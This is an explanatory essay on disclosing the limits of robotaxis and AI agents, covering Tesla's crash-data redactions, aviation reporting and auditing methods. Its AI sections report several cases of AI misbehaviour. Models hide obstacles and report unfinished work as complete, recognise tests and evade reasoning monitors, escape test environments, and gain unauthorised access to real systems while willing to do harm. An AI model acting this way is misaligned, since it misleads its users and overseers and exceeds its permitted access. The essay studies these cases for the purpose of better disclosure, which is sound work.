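Tesla relies on Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information qualifies if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Under NHTSA's rules in 49 CFR Part 512, a company must ask the agency to keep information confidential, and the agency's chief counsel decides whether to do so.

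Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), sent to NHTSA during an audit of its late crash reports, asks the agency to keep the submitted material secret "in perpetuity". It argues that rivals could use the material to improve their software and their methods of investigating incidents, that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand, and that vehicle identification numbers could reveal who owns the cars. The point about investigative methods is plausible. The concern about vehicle numbers is also genuine, but Tesla uses it as a further reason to protect the whole submission, when NHTSA could address it by deleting the numbers.

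Tesla defended the redactions in a lawsuit that the Washington Post brought against NHTSA. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports Tesla's argument that rivals could use the data to judge each version of its technology and perhaps count the crashes linked to it. The Drive quotes the company's concern that rivals could "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. But customers and regulators have good reason to make the same assessment. If Tesla lost sales because people learned that one version crashes more often, the loss would come from information they need.

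The court mostly sided with Tesla on 25 March 2026. *Court opinions* (FOIA Advisor, 2026) reports that the judge allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's written accounts and software versions, but found that it had not justified withholding Tesla's operating-domain data or the information from other manufacturers. The judge wanted more evidence before deciding about crash locations. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) also reports that the judge accepted the claim of competitive harm for the accounts and software versions.

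To decide whether the information was confidential, the judge looked at how Tesla treats its own information, not at how the industry treats similar information, so it made little difference that GM and Ford publish their accounts. The judge also found that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions, and that Tesla could reasonably rely on this practice. A company can therefore strengthen its legal claim to confidentiality by consistently keeping information private, and an agency can strengthen that claim further by rarely refusing the company's requests.

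Critics argue that NHTSA should object to confidentiality claims more often. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say in a letter published in June by Senator Markey's office (2026) that the agency appears to have the power to reject Tesla's claims but doesn't use it. That is a slight overstatement, given the few exceptions, but the general criticism seems fair. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA may also be able to disclose more than it does, because US vehicle safety law lets the Secretary of Transportation publish confidential information when this is necessary to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries.

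The senators also object to Tesla's public claims about safety. They say the company compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags went off with a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Tesla may have an answer, but a company that advertises a favourable comparison has a weak case for withholding the information others need to check it.

Tesla's robotaxis provide some evidence about what disclosure would do. For most of a year, Tesla was the only US robotaxi operator to redact every written crash account. In May 2026 it released all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that in seven of the crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that had stopped or was creeping forward. The redactions had hidden these details, which were favorable to Tesla.

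The other accounts show two patterns that the public needed to know about and couldn't have found from the crash count alone. In five, the car itself touched an object (a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck, one each), which suggests that it had difficulty judging its distance from some stationary objects. In two more, a remote operator took over a stopped car and drove it into a fence at 8 mph in one case and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. Tesla has far more driver-assistance reports, so releasing those would tell its rivals more, but the 17 accounts describe the crashes without revealing how the software works.

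### The Cybercab's certification

Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Tesla certified them itself, as US carmakers do, although one federal safety standard calls for brakes with a foot control. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day to examine the process and data behind the certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is also examining how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards don't apply.

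A week later NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had to answer under oath, with up to $139 million at stake. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla responded, but that the public version of its response is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

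NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla had previously claimed an entire response as confidential, so no public version of it existed. The investigation concerned crashes in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility, so the withheld material probably bore directly on a performance limit.

The Cybercab file may well contain test results and design details that rivals would want. But Tesla's reasons for thinking a standard doesn't apply to its car are a legal argument, and it's hard to see how publishing them would reveal a design. Tesla could publish a list of the standards it considers inapplicable, with its reasons, and keep the test data confidential. Its rival Zoox had to make more of its case in public. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Zoox asked NHTSA for permission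 to run a robotaxi without manual controls and received it in July. Such petitions normally go through public notice and comment. Stan also notes that NHTSA is proposing to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only drive themselves, so the dispute may not last.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a ruling on Tesla's confidentiality claim over the Cybercab answers, which remain secret. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) explains that information under a properly filed claim stays confidential until the chief counsel decides, even if the usual deadline passes. The answers can therefore stay secret indefinitely if NHTSA doesn't rule.

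### Lessons from software security and aviation

For decades, software companies and security researchers have had to decide when to publish a dangerous weakness. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds one tells the company privately before making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, normally gives the company 90 days to fix the problem. If the company releases a fix in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. When attackers are already using the weakness, the company normally gets only seven days.

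The disclosure deadline works because somebody outside the company controls it. Researchers can examine a copy of the software themselves, so they can check both the problem and the fix. The delay is meant to avoid helping attackers before users can protect themselves.

Coordinated disclosure has one advantage for autonomous systems, because a fleet operator can often update every vehicle within days. But outsiders can't obtain a robotaxi to test, and they usually have no deadline to enforce. Delay also protects no one when the danger involves no attacker, since a car may drive into a construction zone whether or not the public knows about the weakness. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as vulnerability to sticker patterns. For most other limits, the fixed deadline for publishing details is the part worth copying, with a warning long before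 then to those who can act on it.

Aviation's confidential reporting system began after a warning reached too few people. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally can also avoid a fine or suspension by reporting within ten days, unless the FAA found them in violation during the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents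 or deliberate violations.

NASA's role in collecting pilots' reports matters because it has no power to punish them. Robotaxi companies have no comparable body to report to. Carmakers and NHTSA pool some driver-assistance data through a partnership that the research organisation MITRE runs, but the partnership publishes combined results, which don't identify the limits of a particular car. Airlines fly many of the same aircraft under common procedures, so one crew's mistake is often relevant to another airline. Robotaxi companies use different software, but a road closure that one fleet handles badly is still worth testing on the others.

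Safety drivers, remote operators and engineers, like pilots, may see a weakness early and fear the consequences of reporting it, so a confidential channel would help them. But most of the evidence is in company logs, so a scheme for autonomous systems would also have to give companies a reason to report. For example, a regulator could reduce the penalty for a company that disclosed a limit within ten days of finding it and before anyone was hurt. The scheme should not protect a company that acts as Cruise did, filing a false report after its car injured someone.

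### A test for redactions

Someone reviewing a redaction can ask what harm disclosure would cause, who would suffer it, how long the danger would last, and who other than the company has checked the claim. The table applies these questions to an invented security weakness and to Tesla's two claims.

| Information withheld | Harm from disclosure | Who would suffer it | How long | Who else has checked |
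|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker pattern that makes a car ignore stop signs (invented) | Strangers could cause crashes | Anyone on the road | Until every car has the fix | The regulator, which has tested the pattern |
| Tesla's accounts of driver-assistance crashes | Rivals could learn about its software | Tesla | Probably less with each new version | NHTSA, and a federal court in March 2026 |
| Tesla's answers about the Cybercab | Tesla's specific reasons aren't public | Presumably Tesla | Unknown | NHTSA has the answers but has published no ruling |

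The sticker pattern should stay secret for now. Tesla's crash accounts have legal protection, but a reviewer could still ask for a version that describes what the car did and leaves out technical details. The Cybercab redaction fails the test until Tesla explains which parts of the file would cause harm if released and NHTSA rules on them.

Harm to the company should count as a reason to withhold information only if it comes from losing something like an invention, not from customers learning that the product is worse than they thought. The reviewer should also expect any withholding to have an end date. A rival might gain from reading about Tesla's current software, but it's hard to see what it would gain in 2040 from an account of a 2025 crash.

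## Disclosing the limits of AI agents

An AI agent that keeps a small firm's books uses the same software as a human bookkeeper to open invoices, copy the figures into a ledger and send payment instructions to the bank. Suppose it can't open one supplier's invoice, skips it, and reports that the month's accounts are complete. Nothing crashes, but the supplier doesn't get paid, and the firm's owner finds out only when the supplier complains. A limit like this is harder to find and describe than a robot's tendency to slide on wet ramps.

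### What changes when the system works through software

Unlike a robotaxi, a general-purpose agent has no defined operating domain. Waymo could take its cars off the freeway, but an agent may accept whatever task a user types, from booking a flight to rewriting a payroll program. Its developer can forbid some uses but can't list the conditions the agent will encounter. A disclosure therefore often has to describe a tendency of the model that could appear in any field, such as reporting unfinished work as finished.

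The models also change quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 18 November it had also released GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and two GPT-6.2 models (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). An operator that spends six weeks testing a model may finish after the developer has replaced it.

Operators add their own instructions and tools. The company that sells the bookkeeping agent decides whether it can pay bills and whether a person approves each payment. It might also tell the agent to finish every job without bothering the customer. That instruction could make the agent less likely to report a missing invoice, and the model's developer probably never tested the model with it.

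Private data also makes monitoring harder. A delivery robot mostly records pavements, but an agent's logs may contain bank details, medical letters and staff disputes. Some business customers have contracts under which the model developer keeps none of their data. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a partial solution called Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise conversations and group them by subject, so that staff can see patterns without reading what individual people wrote. Clio works less well for silent failures, because if the agent wrongly reports that the accounts are complete and the owner thanks it, the log looks like a success.

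### Who can know about a limit

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test results for each version, and patterns across operators where contracts allow | Whether the finished work was right |
| Operator | Its own instructions and tools, its customers' complaints, and the logs it keeps | What changed inside the model, and whether other operators have the same problem |
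| User | Whether the work was right, if they check | Which version did the work, and how often it fails for others |
| Outsider, such as an unpaid supplier | The consequence | That an agent was involved |

Suppose the bookkeeping agent silently skips an invoice in one task out of 500. A firm that gives it 40 tasks a month will have about one failure a year and may put it down to bad luck. An operator with a thousand customers like this will have about 80 failures a month. If one affected customer in ten notices and complains, the operator gets about eight complaints a month, each from a different firm, and customer service could easily treat them as unrelated.

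The model developer could tell the operator that the newest version hides obstacles more often, and the operator could look at those eight complaints together. The EU AI Act already requires model developers to describe their models' limitations to companies that build on them. The operator still has to turn that information into advice for its own customers, who need to know which figures to check and may not know which model they are using.

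### OpenAI's release notes for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discloses a limit of the new models alongside their improvements. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

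Operators that build their own agents on GPT-6.2 without instructions like Codex's should expect more omissions than Codex users see. They would benefit from having the exact wording of Codex's instructions, which they could copy and test with their own tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also gives the problem its own section, "Blocker Deception", and lists it among the card's main findings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, quotes two other main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading over time. This claim goes further than the evidence, but if a model behaves better when it recognises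 a test, the measured rate of omissions is more likely to be too low than too high.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed a limit by comparison, warning that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. This is useful to someone who has learned how far to trust GPT-5.5 and may otherwise trust GPT-5.6 as much. A customer who hasn't used GPT-5.5 also needs to know how often GPT-5.6 does this.

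It isn't always clear which version of a system a report describes. Keverenge reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models declared complete too soon. OpenAI replied that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, their reviews describe a model that customers never received, but readers can't tell which complaints still apply. Including a build number and a date in each review would largely solve this problem.

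An agent's measured performance also depends on the settings used in testing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said that its evaluation scores were "the maximum at any effort", where effort is roughly how much computing the model spends on a task. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better figures for marketing, and that the system card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests. The best score at any setting is a reasonable measure of what a model can do, but it's the wrong figure for disclosing a limit, because a customer who pays for a cheaper setting may see many more failures.

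OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log, and other developers should keep one too. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI recorded that it had revised the results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier run was misconfigured. Anyone who had relied on the old figures could see that they were wrong. Such a log could also list limits that customers discover after release.

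### Anthropic's account of its test incidents

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company promised to update its account and encouraged other developers to search their records. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment.

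Two parts of the July account were wrong. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed some. The company found the missing transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about eight months before Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

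The other error concerned the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete their task. It also accepted that its July account had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter to Congress in which the company had also blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

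Anthropic was right to publish quickly, because this let other developers start checking their own tests. But it could have given the same facts in July and said it hadn't yet established why the models carried on.

The September assessment comes closer to disclosing a limit. It identifies a condition in which the model is given a security exercise, gets mixed signals about whether its surroundings are real, and has no solution within the systems it is permitted to use. Anthropic had never tested that combination before release, and nothing in its audits indicated behaviour this serious. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

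Those rates apply only to that situation. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would understate the risk in that situation, because hardly any of the transcripts involved it. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and the safeguards switched off for the tests would be running. The limit is therefore material to a security company that runs models without those safeguards, and much less so to the bookkeeping firm.

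The improvement in the newer models is also uncertain. In the recreated test, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Mythos 5 during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better afterwards because training improved them or because they recognised the test. Until this is settled, customers shouldn't treat the drop from 80 to 30 per cent as a measured improvement in real use.

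Anthropic also disclosed a weakness in one of its safeguards. It tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. An operator that uses only monitors that review reasoning afterwards would want to know this. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models after release, with criteria for what to report and when. If it also publishes the criteria, outsiders will be able to tell when it hasn't followed them.

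### What the public versions left out

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition included unflattering information about the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its topics a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

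The public version of Anthropic's risk report omitted important evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

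Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, so the public learned that the monitoring had a weakness. The public can't see the examples, and publishing them in full might help someone evade the monitors. Describing what kind of misbehaviour got through, and how often, would be less risky and would help operators decide what to check for themselves.

METR got wider access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. In response, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing, which NHTSA couldn't do with Cruise's reports.

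*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much a small change in wording can hide. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording would have fit 1.3 equally well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company whose estimate is close to an important threshold should publish the estimate and its range.

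Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence itself needs to be public because the science is immature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and good scores on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to pass it. Developers don't yet make many claims about agents that an auditor could check as they would a carmaker's stated braking distance, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about what it means.

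### Scoring companies on transparency

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including what the agent can do, who oversees it and how its developer tested it. The information came from public documents and correspondence with the developers. Only four agents had their own system card. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents and no results from outside testers for 23. Many agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that has its own card, but that card can't cover tools and instructions that another company added later.

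The December 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies that develop foundation models on 100 indicators, giving one point for each disclosure that met the criteria. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies since 2024, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies had become more secretive.

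A company's total score on the index is a poor guide to whether users will hear about its systems' limits. Each indicator counts equally, so a company can make up for saying nothing about known failures by describing its data suppliers. The index also measures only whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was accurate or reached anyone who needed it. In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, objected that many of the first edition's indicators had little to do with transparency, and that the index suited commercial products better than openly released models.

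The scores put some pressure on companies. The average rose from 37 to 58 between the first two editions, after the researchers invited developers to submit information, some of which was new to the public. A buyer can learn more from either index by ignoring the totals and looking up the relevant entry, such as whether the developer has published any safety tests of the agent in question.

### Flaw reports from outsiders

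The bookkeeping agent's customers, and researchers who try it out, may find limits that neither the developer nor the operator has noticed. They often have nowhere to send them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues set out three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025):

- Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and says who might be affected.
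- Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, beyond conventional security holes, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. Many terms of service forbid the kind of testing that reveals flaws.
- A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected. This matters because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others.

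Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, published a template promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research. Companies' own programmes remain narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted. Google's AI reward programme, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make its products take unauthorised actions, but directs complaints about what a model writes to the ordinary feedback button. OpenAI's safety reward programme, started in March 2026, covers attacks in which planted text takes over a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

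That reliability rule suits attacks and saves OpenAI's staff from chasing flukes, but it would exclude most performance limits. An agent that silently skips one invoice in 500 could leave thousands of suppliers unpaid, even though no attacker is involved and it fails far less than half the time. A report form for such limits should ask how many times the reporter tried the task and how many times it failed. Twenty reports with both figures would let the developer estimate a failure rate, though the estimate would probably be too high because people who have just had a failure are the most likely to report.

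### How fast a stated limit expires

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents could do. They collected 240 real projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. People then judged whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

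A business told in October 2025 that agents fail nearly all freelance projects had accurate information. Thirteen months later, the same statement would have misled it badly. Fable 5.2 still failed on about 59 per cent of projects, so a warning to check the work would have remained sound, but the business would have needed the new figure to decide how much checking was worthwhile. The name of the model matters as much as the date. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent of projects, half the rate of Fable 5.2.

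Limits can also get worse, as the omissions in GPT-6.2 show. Reassurances should expire sooner than warnings, because an outdated reassurance leaves users exposed to risk, while an outdated warning wastes some of their time. This applies particularly to METR's judgement that risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, which could stop being true as soon as a more capable model arrives.

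A disclosure about an agent therefore needs everything in the notice about the sliding robot, plus several additions. It has to identify the model and its settings, because the best score may come from a setting the customer doesn't use. It has to describe the operator's instructions and tools, which can make a limit better or worse. It should state whether the figures come from tests or real use, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the tests. It also needs the previous version's rate, a record of corrections and an expiry date. For the bookkeeping agent, the operator might publish this:

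| Item | Statement (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent can't open an invoice, for example because the file is damaged or needs a password. |
| Consequence | It may leave the invoice out and report that the accounts are complete. |
| Rate | 42 times in 6,000 tests with an unreadable invoice, or 7.0 per 1,000 (95 per cent interval 5.0 to 9.5). |
| Previous version | 15 times in 6,000 tests, or 2.5 per 1,000 (interval 1.4 to 4.1). |
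| Model and settings | Model 3.2, build of 4 November 2026, medium effort. |
| Instructions and tools | Product release 18, which can read email and write to the ledger. Its instructions tell it to list any file it can't open. |
| Evidence | Tests on copied folders. The model remarked that it might be in a test in 3 per cent of runs. There is no rate for real use, because the operator doesn't keep customers' files. |
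| What users should do | Before closing the month, check that the ledger has as many invoices as the folder. |
| Withheld | The test files, which contain real suppliers' bank details. An outside accountant has examined them. |
| Corrections | 20 November 2026: this rate replaces an earlier figure of 4.1 per 1,000, which left out files with passwords. |
| Expires | 31 January 2027, or as soon as the model, settings, instructions or tools change. |

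An expiry date this short would be unreasonable for a robot, because its maker might need months to record enough encounters with wet ramps. But the operator of a software agent can run thousands of copies of a task at once, so it can repeat all 6,000 tests before it accepts a new model. If the rate has risen, the operator can keep the old version, provided the developer still offers it, or warn customers before they close their next month's accounts.

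## Checking that a disclosure is true and complete

Most readers can't fully check a disclosure, because the company that wrote it also holds the evidence. The owner of a small firm, for example, can count the invoices in a folder but can't repeat the 6,000 tests behind the bookkeeping agent's failure rate. A reviewer, such as a regulator's engineer, a hospital's software buyer or a school district's lawyer, can still compare what the company has published with what other people observed.

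### A reviewer's procedure

1. Compare the company's count with a source it doesn't control, such as police records or bus cameras. Match the events one by one, because two totals can agree while the lists differ.
2. Ask how often the system met the condition, including all the times it coped.
3. Set the date of each event against the software that the machine was running. The release date isn't enough, since an update can take weeks to reach a whole fleet.
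4. Test whether the stated cause explains every event. A single event from before the cause existed shows that the explanation is incomplete.
5. Look for the same failure after the remedy, even if it now has a different cause.

Regulators can demand most of this material. In one of its inquiries into Waymo, NHTSA asked for the software version, date, local time, coordinates and crash-report number of each incident. A reviewer without legal powers can ask for the same details and, if refused, should record which checks they could not do.

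### What the US crash data miss

A second source is necessary because companies' own lists are often incomplete. Consumer Reports says in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that many companies with driving automation have "drastically underreported crashes" under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. It doesn't estimate how many crashes are missing, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate.

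A company can underreport crashes without being dishonest, because it can report only those it knows about. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags inflate in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record.

Companies also fail to report crashes they do know about. In 2025 NHTSA began an audit after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. Honda admitted in 2014 that it had left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its reports to NHTSA over 11 years. It blamed this largely on data entry and coding errors, and NHTSA fined it $70 million.

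A change in reporting rules can look like an improvement in safety. Consumer Reports points out that carmakers no longer have to report a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance merely because a car needed towing. The number of reported Level 2 crashes would probably have dropped in the summer of 2025 even if the cars crashed just as often.

### Estimating the events that nobody listed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of incidents. Suppose a company lists 40 collisions between its delivery robots and pedestrians in one city, the police and hospitals list 30, and 24 appear on both lists.

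The outside list serves as a sample of all the collisions. The company recorded 24 of those 30, or 80 per cent, so it probably recorded about 80 per cent of the total. If 40 collisions are 80 per cent of the total, the total is 50:

*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of events on both. Together the lists contain 46 different collisions (40 + 30 − 24), so the estimate implies that about four are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from 46 to about 55.

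The formula assumes that the two sources miss events independently, which is rarely true. When a robot hits someone on a busy street at noon, its sensors will probably register the impact and a witness may call the police, but both may miss a glancing blow on a dark street. The following table divides the same invented events by time of day.

| When the collision happened | Company's list | Outside list | On both lists | Estimated total |
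|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30 | 22 | 22 | 30 |
| Night | 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| All, without dividing them | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |

The separate estimates add up to 70, so the company's list covers only 57 per cent of the collisions. The undivided estimate was too low because nearly all the matches came from daytime, when both sources work well. The night figure is very rough because it is based on only two matches, but the reviewer can use it to decide where to look.

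Dividing the data can't reveal collisions that neither source could have recorded. If the robots also bump into people in a park where there is no mobile signal and nobody calls the police, the table will not change, and the true total will be above 70. The overlap also grows if the company adds events to its list after hearing about them from the police, so a reviewer should ask for the list as it stood before those additions.

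The estimate can also be too high if the reviewer fails to recognise the same collision on both lists, or if each source tends to record collisions that the other misses.

### Audits and whistleblowers

If the company is the only source of data on its failures, an auditor has to examine its internal records. The auditor should choose which records to examine, because the company could leave out its worst trips. For example, the auditor could watch 500 randomly chosen robot trips and check whether each failure is on the company's list. Repair invoices, insurance claims and towing bills are also useful, because staff create them for purposes other than disclosure. The company should not have a veto over the findings, even if it doesn't intend to use it. Anthropic had such a veto over METR's review.

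Employees sometimes know what a count leaves out. In 2023 Lukasz Krupski, who had worked for Tesla in Norway, gave the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* a large set of internal files. They included thousands of customer complaints about unwanted acceleration and braking, which no outsider could have collected.

Under US law, an employee or contractor of a carmaker, parts supplier or dealer who tells the regulator, NHTSA, about a safety defect or a reporting violation can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties if these exceed $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall faulty engines. Hyundai had dismissed him. Federal law also bars these companies from retaliating against staff who report defects, but someone who works for a firm that only operates another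 company's cars may not qualify.

California's SB 53 gives AI workers narrower protection. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It would not protect an engineer who reports that a bookkeeping agent skips invoices. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

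These laws mostly protect reports of danger or lawbreaking. A company can publish a misleadingly incomplete notice without breaking any rule, and an employee who leaks the missing figures may then have no protection.

### Waymo's account of its school bus problem

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading children on a two-lane road without a median, as Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The bus signals them to stop with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall report with NHTSA covering 3,067 vehicles because its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while the signals were still active.

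Waymo traced this behaviour to a software release of 20 August that it deployed broadly in mid-September. The cars already had instructions to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, so a car stopped for a school bus might wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off.

The first event Waymo attributed to the release happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in how often the cars passed school buses. Waymo installed a fix on the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

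This account is better than those in most recall notices because it names the condition, the cause and the software versions. It could also be checked against an outside source. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, all 519 buses in the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally.

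### Comparing it with the school districts' records

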